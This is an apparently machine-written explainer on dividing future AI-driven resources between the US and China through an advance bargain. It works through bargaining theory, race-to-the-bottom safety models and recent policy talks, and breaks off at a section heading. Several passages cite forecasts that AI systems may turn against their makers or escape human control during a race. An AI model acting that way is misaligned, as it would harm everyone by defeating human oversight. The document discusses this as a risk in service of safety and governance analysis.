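# Dividing the Future Between Rival Powers Instead of Winner-Take-All

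## The choice between winning everything and agreeing on shares

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is publicly known to have built it, but companies in the United States and China are trying, and both governments treat the contest as a matter of national power. People who plan for superintelligence often assume that the first to build it will control the future and everyone else will get whatever the winner allows. There is a small literature on whether the rivals would do better to agree on a division beforehand. Each side would give up its chance of having everything in return for a share, meaning the part of future resources or power that the agreement assigns to it. Companies or coalitions could also make such an agreement, but most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind.

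### Why a race could have one winner

The usual argument starts from the speed of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) describes how early superintelligent systems might quickly build more advanced ones, which would speed up other technologies in turn. This would turn small leads into large ones. Suppose AI research in one country starts running at ten times its old pace six months before a rival's does. By the time the rival reaches that point, the leader has done five years of work at the old pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks this could come soon. In an interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as a median estimate for the full automation of AI research.

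If the gap grew wide enough, the leader would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on all other powers and keep that position indefinitely. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 but lost that monopoly in 1949. A lead in AI might last, partly because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of its elites or its public. Many past regimes fell when they lost that support.

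The winner could also take so much that everything any state owns today is negligible by comparison. Bostrom and colleagues expect self-replicating spacecraft some years after superintelligence, which would bring between 10^18 and 10^20 stars within reach. They estimate that this could support roughly 10^35 human lives over the remaining life of the universe. A power that came second could therefore keep its territory, cities and army and still lose nearly everything there was to win.

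Bostrom and colleagues say only that extreme concentration is a real possibility, and more likely in an AI transition than in ordinary times. The race could also end with no state winning. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario with a policy plan attached, Thomas Larsen and colleagues recall their earlier prediction that the race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, one of those colleagues, thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn against their makers.

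### A bargain over 100 units

The terms for describing an agreed division come from bargaining theory, and a small example illustrates most of them. Two powers, A and B, face a future with 100 units of resources. If they race, each has an even chance of taking all 100, and the loser gets nothing. This gamble is their no-deal outcome, meaning what each power expects if they reach no agreement.

Comparing the gamble with a guaranteed share requires knowing how much each side values different amounts. Economists measure this with utility, a number for how good an outcome is by a party's own standards. If the utility of an amount is its square root, 100 units have a utility of 10 and 25 units have a utility of 5. The first quarter of the resources then provides half the utility of the whole. This pattern, in which each further unit adds less than the one before, is called diminishing returns.

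The race gives each side an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages to 5. A guaranteed 25 units is also worth 5, so 25 units is the certainty equivalent of the race, the guaranteed amount that a party finds exactly as good as the gamble. Any division that gives each side more than 25 units is better for both than racing. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which here runs from just over 25 units for A to just under 75. The surplus left to divide is the total minus the two certainty equivalents, 100 − 25 − 25 = 50 units.

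An even split gives each side a utility of about 7.1, compared with 5 from the race. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement when at least one party gains and none loses. Every division inside the range is a Pareto improvement on the race, including one that gives A 74 units and B 26. The concept shows that a deal is worth having, but not which deal to choose, so the two sides can agree that they should not race and still disagree about how to divide 50 units.

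The range of acceptable splits changes with each side's odds of winning. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, A will want at least 36 units and B will accept anything above 16. The stronger side can hold out for a larger share, even if an outsider thinks the split is unfair.

Beliefs about the odds can also prevent a deal. If each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will want at least 64 of the 100 units, so no division can satisfy both. In this example, the two sides can be somewhat overconfident and still find a division, but not if both put their own chances above about 71 percent.

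The possibility that nobody wins has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the race ends with AI out of human control and neither power getting anything, and that the two powers are otherwise equally likely to win. The least that each will accept drops from 25 units to 16, and the surplus rises from 50 to 68. That holds only if the agreement removes the danger. If the two powers settled their shares but kept building at the same reckless pace, they would still face most of the risk.

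### Gifts, pauses and standoffs

An agreed share differs from a gift from the victor because the other side obtained it while it could still have won, and has a claim to it. Bostrom and colleagues use the term epsilon-magnanimity for a very small amount of generosity that does a great deal of good because the giver is so rich. In their example, a state could provide everyone on Earth with an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its output, so what matters most is that it gives more than zero. This might be a fine outcome for the recipients, but the victor decides the amount, and the next leader can stop giving.

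Generous powers also have less to gain from a treaty, provided that each believes the other is generous. In the example above, suppose both powers expect the winner to leave the loser 1 of the 100 units. Losing is then a little less terrible, so the least that each will accept rises from 25 units to about 30, and the surplus shrinks from 50 to 40.

Agreements to slow or stop AI development are separate from agreements on shares, and they get far more public attention. *AI 2040* proposes a verified deal between the United States and China that would ban runaway intelligence explosions and delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries would make AI research public and let others catch up. If the deal broke down, they would destroy the data centres built since it was made, so that nobody could race from a better starting point than before. Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who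 wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a stricter agreement, and has urged President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Sanders, 2026).

Deals of this kind settle what the parties may build and when, but not who gets what afterwards. If a pause ended in 2040 with the two powers evenly matched, each would face the same gamble as before, though with better safety research. An agreement to divide the future might calm a race by making second place bearable, but it would not stop anyone from building or limit how fast they built. The two kinds of deal could be combined, and the AI Futures Project lists a space governance plan among the speculative supplements to its scenario.

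A balance of power can also look like a division. Two states that cannot defeat each other will each end up controlling part of the world, with no treaty and perhaps no conversation. Such a balance lasts as long as their forces stay roughly equal, and a state that pulls ahead can take more without breaking a promise. An agreed division is supposed to hold when strength shifts, but that is when it is least credible. Some proposals would therefore deliberately maintain a balance of forces to enforce shares that the parties had already negotiated.

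### Where the idea comes from

In his work on the causes of war, the political scientist James Fearon argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to fighting, since they could divide the stakes according to each side's chance of winning and avoid the war. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies Fearon's argument to a race for the first artificial general intelligence.

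Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, gives the example of a race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems. The welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wild habitat. Each side has an even chance of winning and imposing its values on everything within reach. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat 0, so racing has an expected value of 50 for each. Suppose they instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not depend on. Tomasik guesses that both sides might rate this at about 60. Part of the gain arises because the two sides care most about different things, which the 100-unit example left out.

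Tomasik accepts that each party's share in such a bargain depends on its power, and that there seems to be no way around this. Some agents would be right to refuse a bargain. For example, someone who thought that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would rather have a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe than half of it for certain. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. The easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave, because afterwards the parties are too far apart to negotiate or check on one another.

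In a 2018 talk in London, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that if resources grew a thousandfold, taking everything would be only slightly better than taking a reasonable share. Drexler added that serious policy discussion could not yet start from that assumption, but that the groundwork should be ready for when it could.

In the 2018 revision of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues discuss resource-satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. One example is a decent income for every living person. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. They also argue for insurance, in the form of a scheme set up in advance that spreads some of the winnings. Most people would gain from it because nobody knows who will build advanced AI first,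 and most would much rather be sure of power over their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of power over ten lives. The paper considers humanity as a whole and does not work out terms between two rivals.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, models a division of the future between the United States and China numerically and concludes that the two should settle it while neither knows who would win. Forethought considers several kinds of early agreement and rates those between major powers as the most promising but the least tractable. They face a commitment problem, because a side that later found it could take everything would have a strong reason to break the deal.

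### What governments are discussing in late 2026

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Trump and Xi met later that week, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in particular. The Chinese announcement has almost the same wording but says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both announcements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel.

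Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips.

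Chinese official writing has begun to treat an intelligence explosion as a serious danger. Four days before Trump's remark, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that such an explosion could threaten human survival and produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The *Qiushi* essay did not call for slowing down.

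No government is publicly known to have proposed dividing future resources or power with a rival. The announced talks concern accidents, military use and the exchange of views, and they are taking place while the rivals openly compete for the lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariffs to be the unfinished business.

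## How much a share is worth, and what that does to the race

### Diminishing returns and linear values

In the 100-unit example, both powers valued resources by their square root, so each preferred any guaranteed share above 25 units to an even chance of all 100. Powers that value resources differently would reach different bargains. A power has linear values if twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, however much it already has. To such a power, an even chance of 100 units is worth the same as a guaranteed 50. Two such powers would have no surplus to divide, because their certainty equivalents add up to 100 units. If one power had linear values and the other valued resources by their square root, the surplus would be 25 units.

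People rarely have linear values when they buy things for themselves, since a second house adds less than the first. Linear values are more natural for someone with a moral or ideological project. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will value a second galaxy about as much as the first, because it can hold about as many people. Even two powers with linear values could gain from a deal if racing were dangerous enough. Suppose they are evenly matched, each values the whole future at 100 units, and there is a one-in-five chance that nobody wins. Each then has a 40 percent chance of taking everything, so the race is worth 40 units to each. A deal that removed the danger would give them 20 more units to divide.

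The resource-satiable values that Bostrom and colleagues describe are at the other extreme. A government that wanted only a good life for its citizens could achieve nearly all of that with a tiny fraction of the resources superintelligence might make available. Real governments probably have a mixture of aims. Suppose a power gets 90 percent of the value it sees in the future from its first unit of resources, and the other 10 percent grows evenly up to 100 units. It would prefer one guaranteed unit to a 50 percent chance of all 100. Beyond that first unit, it would bargain like a power with purely linear values, because its remaining gains are all linear.

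### Drexler's argument from growth

Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives a fuller version of his claim that taking everything would be only slightly better than taking a reasonable share. He uses "Paretotopian" to describe futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

Drexler starts from the usual view that total resources are fixed and one side's gain is the other's loss. He then measures value logarithmically, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. AI could multiply the total many times over within decision-makers' planning horizons, whereas the world economy has typically grown by about 3.5 percent a year. A side that tries to take far more than others think fair risks opposition, conflict and losses. Drexler also assumes that one side's resources need not threaten the other's security. If all of this holds, each side does best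 by aiming for a division that the others will accept as reasonably fair.

Suppose utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase adds 1. Two sides start with 0.5 each, and the total then grows from 1 to 1,000. A side that gets half has 500, which is 1,000 times what it started with, for a gain of 3.00. A side that gets nine tenths has 900, for a gain of 3.26. The extra 400 units add only 0.26. If a failed grab leaves a side where it started, trying for nine tenths has a higher expected utility than accepting half only if the risk of failure is below about 8 percent.

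If the total grows only 1.5-fold, a side that starts with 0.5 ends up with 0.75 if it gets half, a gain of 0.18 on a base-10 log scale, and 1.35 if it gets nine tenths, a gain of 0.43. Grabbing is then the better choice at any risk of failure below about 59 percent. The victim also has more reason to fight, since it would end up with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. After 1,000-fold growth, a side left with one tenth would still be 200 times richer than at the start.

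Drexler admits that a logarithm fits real preferences poorly across such scales. It implies that going from $100,000 to $200,000 matters as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, while most people living on $100,000 a year would care far more about the first. Correcting this strengthens the argument, because the extra 400 units are then worth even less than the logarithm implies. Suppose x units are worth x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 as x grows. Half of the enlarged total is then worth 0.998 and nine tenths is worth 0.999, so a grab is worthwhile only if the risk of failure is below about 0.1 percent.

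Drexler also says decision-makers must face the whole expansion as a single choice. If growth arrived in many small steps, each side would compare the next step with what it already had, and grabbing might look as tempting at each step as it does in the 1.5-fold case.

Whether a grab is worthwhile depends a lot on what happens to a side that tries and fails. If that side still ends up with a tenth of the enlarged total, instead of falling back to where it started, a grab is worthwhile at any risk of failure below about 27 percent. This holds whether the total grows 1.5-fold or 1,000-fold, because growth adds the same amount to every outcome when value is measured logarithmically. The prospect of enormous growth discourages a grab only if the struggle could destroy that growth, for example through a nuclear war or the loss of control over AI. It would do much less to discourage a power that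 expected a quick and bloodless victory.

### Rank, security and ideology

The argument also depends on what the two sides want resources for. The figures below show the highest risk of failure at which trying for nine tenths of the resources is still better than accepting half, assuming a side that fails ends up back where it started.

| What the side values | Total grows 1.5-fold | Total grows 1,000-fold |
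|---|---|---|
| Resources, measured by a logarithm | 59% | 8% |
| Resources, with linear values | 71% | 44% |
| Only its share of the total | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |

A side in the bottom row cares only about how much it has compared with its rival. Economists call goods valued this way positional goods, and status is the usual example. Growth gives this side nothing, because half of 1,000 is the same share as half of 1. In his 2018 talk, Drexler suggested that growth could end poverty without changing anyone's rank, with billionaires building starships while the people at the bottom had only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but two powers that each want to be first cannot both succeed. Drexler concedes in his essay that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

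Security is partly positional too, since an army that is large enough against one neighbour may be useless against a stronger one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the common assumption in international relations that states care above all about their own survival. On this view, being at the mercy of an adversary is about as bad as human extinction, and a huge increase in wealth does little to make up for it. Drexler believes defence can be made stable even between sides with very unequal resources, and that purely defensive systems could end the arms race. This may be the most important premise, but he says a full treatment is beyond the scope of the essay. If he is wrong, a state with 100 units, however rich it had become, might still fear a neighbour with 900.

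Ideologies with linear values are a less severe problem than purely positional aims, because their followers gain from growth. They would still accept a 44 percent risk of losing nearly everything for a chance at nine tenths of the resources, unless they didn't mind who held the resources as long as someone used them well.

Leaders may also want different things from the people they govern. An ordinary citizen might live equally well in a country with 500 units or with 900. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat each state as a single rational actor, but acknowledge that a ruling party also wants to stay in power and may make short-term decisions that harm the nation. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat other states would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their own country.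 If they won the race, those people could end up ruling personally. Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing about what most citizens want than what their leaders might want.

### Why the fear of losing makes a race less safe

The value of second place also affects how carefully the rivals build. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

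A team's utility is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When rivals are bitter enemies, it can be rational for them to take extreme risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rational actors may prefer a 10 percent chance of human extinction to a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, the United States will build. But a share that the United States could count on would make a Chinese victory less bad.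 If China's project carried the same 10 percent risk, the United States would prefer to hold back as long as it thought a safe Chinese victory, with that share, was less than about 44 percent as bad as losing control.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety the teams will choose. Take the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, and suppose that one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. However, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

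s = μ / (en).

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it falls as enmity falls. If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses full safety.

An agreed share reduces enmity by bringing the loser's position closer to the winner's. The size of the reduction depends on how the teams value resources, because it is determined by the utility of the loser's share as a fraction of the utility of the winner's. The next figures apply the formula to two teams with μ = 0.5, so dropping all precautions helps a team twice as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

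| Units to winner and loser | Enmity, square-root values | Risk of disaster | Enmity, linear values | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 90 and 10 | 0.67 | 63% | 0.89 | 72% |
| 75 and 25 | 0.42 | 41% | 0.67 | 63% |
| 64 and 36 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.44 | 43% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

Giving the loser ten units reduces the risk noticeably if teams get diminishing returns from additional units, but hardly at all if they value every unit equally. The risk can fall to zero only because the model allows any team to make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, and nobody knows whether that is true of superintelligence.

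Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader then knows exactly how close the runner-up is and can cut safety to stay ahead. In the example above, this knowledge raises the risk at an enmity of 0.25 from zero to 42 percent. The inspections needed to check a deal on shares could create the same danger by showing the rivals how close the race is.

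Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to this model a pledge by the winning firm to give a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how little the firms value those causes. Pledging half the prize halves enmity if the firms value the causes as much as their own winnings (d = 0), but changes nothing if they think the causes worthless (d = 1). For the same reason, a share made up of things the loser does not want would not reduce enmity. A share the loser did not expect to receive would not reduce it either, and Bova and colleagues warn that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

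Even a share that everyone believed in would be worth nothing if the winner's AI escaped control. Suppose a rival promises a power 36 units but has a one-in-four chance of keeping its AI under control. The power can expect to receive them one time in four.

### What newer models add

In most models from the past year, a smaller prize slows the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three AI companies in a period of rapid progress, starting from an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Halving the commercial winner's share of the industry's value cut the risk to 49 percent. The companies also reduced the computing power they put into making AI more capable from 50 percent of their total to 8 percent. When arriving early no longer affected who won the prize, the risk fell to 12 percent.

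These results show the direction of the effect better than its size. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from real companies. The companies in the model also move too fast for a second reason, which is that each considers only part of the danger it creates for the others. The two causes multiply each other, so how much of the slowdown is credited to each depends on which is removed first. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest for the prize explains less than half of the extra danger on average.

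Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about states. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control. Their "winner's advantage" corresponds to enmity, but they also allow losing control to be much worse than losing the race. One of their settings implies that a mutual pause between evenly matched states is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, that threshold drops to about 0.8. For a state whose rival is already racing, the threshold for pausing is much higher, at 8.9, or 5.9 with the smaller advantage.

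Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about whether fear will restrain states. Tan considers two states that are both close to deploying a powerful AI and would suffer equally if the first to deploy lost control. Each state would suffer the same harm from a disaster whether it or its rival went first, so the prospect of disaster does not make it wait, however terrible the disaster would be.

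Giving the second state a share of the prize matters because it narrows the gap between going first and going second. If the share is half, neither state has a reason to rush. Tan calculates the smallest share that would make the states as patient as a planner who cared about both. It is a third of the prize if the expected cost of disaster equals the cost of building the AI, and about 48 percent if the expected cost of disaster is ten times the cost of building it. These shares are hard to achieve, and they are this large partly because Tan's states value each additional part of the prize equally. The size of the disaster also cancels out of a state's decision only on the assumption that if it waits, its rival will deploy with the same chance of disaster. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, the size of the disaster would matter again, as it does for Roussel and colleagues.

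Tan identifies a motive for racing that no share can remove. Suppose a state thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping its own AI under control, but that its rival has only an 80 percent chance. It then believes that going first would reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, even if the rival has promised it half of everything. If both states think they are the more careful one, both have this reason to hurry. Only evidence about each other's safety, or common safety rules, could change their minds.

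Lower enmity does not always make restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. A firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. If the rival's progress does a lot of harm, racing side by side brings little profit, so both firms gain more from slowing down together. In one version of the model, reducing this harm from 1.5 to 0.5 triples the danger needed before the firms can sustain a slower pace, from 0.25 to 0.75. But an agreed share would also reduce what each firm gains from its own progress, which makes restraint easier, so the overall effect is unclear. The paper is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

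Distrust can keep a race going even when both sides would rather stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider a technology so dangerous that each firm wants to stop if the other does, but each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms might stop at once or race to the end. A generous share would not remove this distrust, because a firm that expects its rival to continue until disaster does not expect to collect it.

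*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their general willingness to take risks only partly explained their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. A believable promise of a share might reduce that fear, but it would have less effect on an established habit of cutting corners.

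## Why the best time to bargain is before the winner is known

While the United States and China are both unsure who would win a race, each can give up part of what it would have as the winner in return for protection against losing. Once a power knows it has won, it no longer has a reason to trade for that protection. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, published by Forethought, compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which a homeowner can do only before lightning strikes.

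### A race for 10,000 units

Moorhouse assumes that the United States and China each have 10 units of resources today. If they race, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. The United States wins with probability p and China with probability 1 − p. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0.

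Racing therefore gives the United States an expected utility of 4p and a certainty equivalent of 10^(4p) units, the amount whose logarithm is 4p. The same steps give China a certainty equivalent of 10^(4(1−p)). At even odds both come to 10^2, or 100 units, so each power would rather have 1 percent of the resources for certain than a coin toss for nearly all of them. The surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

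| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

Some division is better for both sides than racing unless one is certain to win, but the divisions both would accept become more lopsided as one side's chance of winning approaches certainty. If p is the American chance of winning, the United States will accept an even split as long as 4p is no more than the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, about 3.70, so p can be as high as 0.925. The same limit applies to China's chance, so both will accept an even split when the American chance is between about 8 and 92 percent.

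A power with a 90 percent chance of taking everything would still settle for half, because its utility grows with the logarithm of its resources. Going from 5,000 units to 10,000 adds only 0.3 to utility, while falling from 5,000 to 1 takes away 3.7. If both powers valued resources by their square root, the favourite would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 70 percent.

### What waiting costs

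Moorhouse argues that both powers should want to settle as early as possible, whatever the current odds. The argument begins with the premise that rational powers' best guess of next year's p must equal today's p, even though they know p will change. If they expected next year's news to favour the United States, they would already have raised their estimate. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

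The other step is that the surplus shrinks more when the odds move away from even than it grows when they move back by the same amount. So news that is equally likely to push the odds either way reduces the surplus on average.

In an example that is not in the paper, the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and a year of results will either raise this to 90 percent or lower it to 70, with equal probability. The surplus today is about 8,409 units. It will be 6,016 if the chance rises and 9,353 if the chance falls, for an average of 7,685.

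Moorhouse finds that if the two powers always divide the surplus in a fixed way, the weaker side, here China, should settle quickly rather than wait for the odds to swing back. The favourite has a reason to hold out. Suppose they always halve the surplus. A deal today then gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait until next year, the United States would get either 6,989 or 5,308, an uncertain prospect that is worth 6,091 units to it and only 3,759 to China. China can therefore offer the United States 400 more units to settle today. That would give the United States 6,189 and leave China 3,811, which is more than waiting is worth to either of them.

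Moorhouse describes this payment as coming out of the surplus that delay would destroy, which overstates the loss from delay. A deal next year would still divide all 10,000 units, so the two powers would lose only their protection against the news that arrives during that year. In this example, that protection is worth about 150 units to them together, although the average surplus falls by 724. The loss becomes very large when the race might end before they talk again. At even odds, a power that misses its chance to settle for 5,000 units is left with a gamble worth only 100 units to it.

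Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, find that countries form environmental coalitions more easily before they know how a problem will affect each of them, because their positions are then more alike. Better scientific information can leave them worse off as a group. Later models of climate treaties give conflicting results on whether this holds when countries are strongly averse to risk, so the finding is only modest support for early bargaining.

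An early deal may also be fairer. Moorhouse compares it with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people behind the veil would choose the rules that maximize a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Two evenly matched powers are partly behind such a veil, since neither knows which will win. Once one of them is ahead, it can use its lead to demand better terms.

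Some readers dispute that such deals must come early or never. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Moorhouse's forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposed that the parties could agree on general principles of exchange now and trust wiser successors to work out the terms. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post suggests that even without an earlier contract, some kinds of agents might think the matter through afterwards and share their gains as though everyone had bought insurance. Either approach would reduce the danger of fixing terms that people come to regret, but both rely on a winner who wants to share.

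### Which division they would choose

Moorhouse works out which divisions both powers would accept and leaves the choice among them to negotiation. The calculations below extend the model and are not in the paper.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict which division the two sides would choose. Each side's gain from a division is the utility it would get minus the utility it expects without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains largest. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions at once: it never picks a division that could be improved for one side without hurting the other, it treats sides in identical positions identically, it does not depend on the scale used to measure utility, and removing options the sides would not have chosen does not change its answer.

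With p = 0.8, racing gives the United States a utility of 3.2 and China a utility of 0.8. If the United States gets x units, the product is

(log x − 3.2) × (log(10,000 − x) − 0.8),

and it is largest when x is about 7,850. The United States gains 0.69 in utility and China gains 2.53. China concedes most of the resources because it is so badly off without a deal that even 2,150 units would be an enormous improvement.

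The Nash solution gives each power 5,000 units at even odds, and gives the favourite about 8,850 at p = 0.9. In this model, the shares stay fairly close to the odds of winning. Splitting the surplus equally at p = 0.8 would instead give the United States only 5,789 units, so the two powers could agree on every assumption and still disagree over who should get some 2,000 units.

The choice of rule also affects who wants to wait. In the example where p moves from 80 percent to either 90 or 70, the Nash solution would give the favourite 7,848 units today, while waiting is worth only 7,805 to it. The favourite would therefore prefer to settle now, even without being offered anything extra. China would lose more by waiting, because it would get 2,152 units today and waiting is worth only 1,895 to it.

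### Milder defeats and shared catastrophes

The surplus is so large in Moorhouse's model partly because the loser keeps only one unit in 10,000. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building artificial general intelligence first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state might struggle to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

Suppose the winner would keep 9,000 units and leave the loser 1,000, from kindness or because it could not take them. At even odds, racing is then worth 3,000 units to each side, and the surplus falls from 9,800 to 4,000. Both sides would then accept only divisions that give each of them between 3,000 and 7,000 units. If the loser kept only 100 units, the surplus would still be about 8,000.

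Sharing risk can help both sides even if neither could crush the other. Moorhouse gives a smaller example in which one side will end up with 100 units and the other with 25, each side is equally likely to be either, and utility is the square root of the units held. Splitting the 125 units evenly raises each side's expected utity from 7.5 to 7.91. Each side values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 56.25 units (its certainty equivalent), so the surplus is 12.5 units, a tenth of the total. Two powers expecting a rivalry this mild would gain something from a deal, but perhaps too little to justify an unprecedented treaty.

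A catastrophe that ruins both sides has a much larger effect. Suppose racing carries a chance q of leaving each power with 1 unit, a deal removes the danger, and the United States is certain to win any race that doesn't end in disaster. Without the danger it would demand everything. With it, racing has a utility of 4(1 − q), and an even split is at least as good when

4(1 − q) ≤ 3.70,

which means that q is at least about 7.5 percent. The threshold is about 30 percent for a favourite with square-root values and 50 percent for one with linear values. It would be lower if the favourite thought extinction worse than defeat. If a catastrophe were as much worse than losing as winning is better, a certain favourite with logarithmic values would take an even split at any risk above about 3.8 percent.

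Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not escape control under current conditions, a risk far above these thresholds. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he also put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing down. If a deal left that much risk, q would have to exceed about 21 percent before a favourite certain of winning would accept half. A leader who put the risk of racing at 50 percent would accept, but one who thought their own laboratories would probably keep control might not.

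In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman (2026) objects that a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead or how the gains are distributed. The terms most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. The model supports this objection. If q is 50 percent and the United States is otherwise certain to win, the United States would accept as little as 100 units and China would accept just over 1. Both sides then prefer nearly every division to racing, so the danger gives them a strong reason to agree but hardly helps them choose the terms. The Nash solution gives the United States about 6,600 units, compared with all 10,000 if there were no danger. American negotiators might see that as a large concession for reducing a risk that China faces too.

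Unless racing destroys something, powers with linear values still have no surplus to divide, so they lose nothing by waiting for news. A deal would give them a surplus of 1,000 units if it prevented either a 10 percent chance of losing everything or a war certain to destroy a tenth of the resources.

### When each side expects to win

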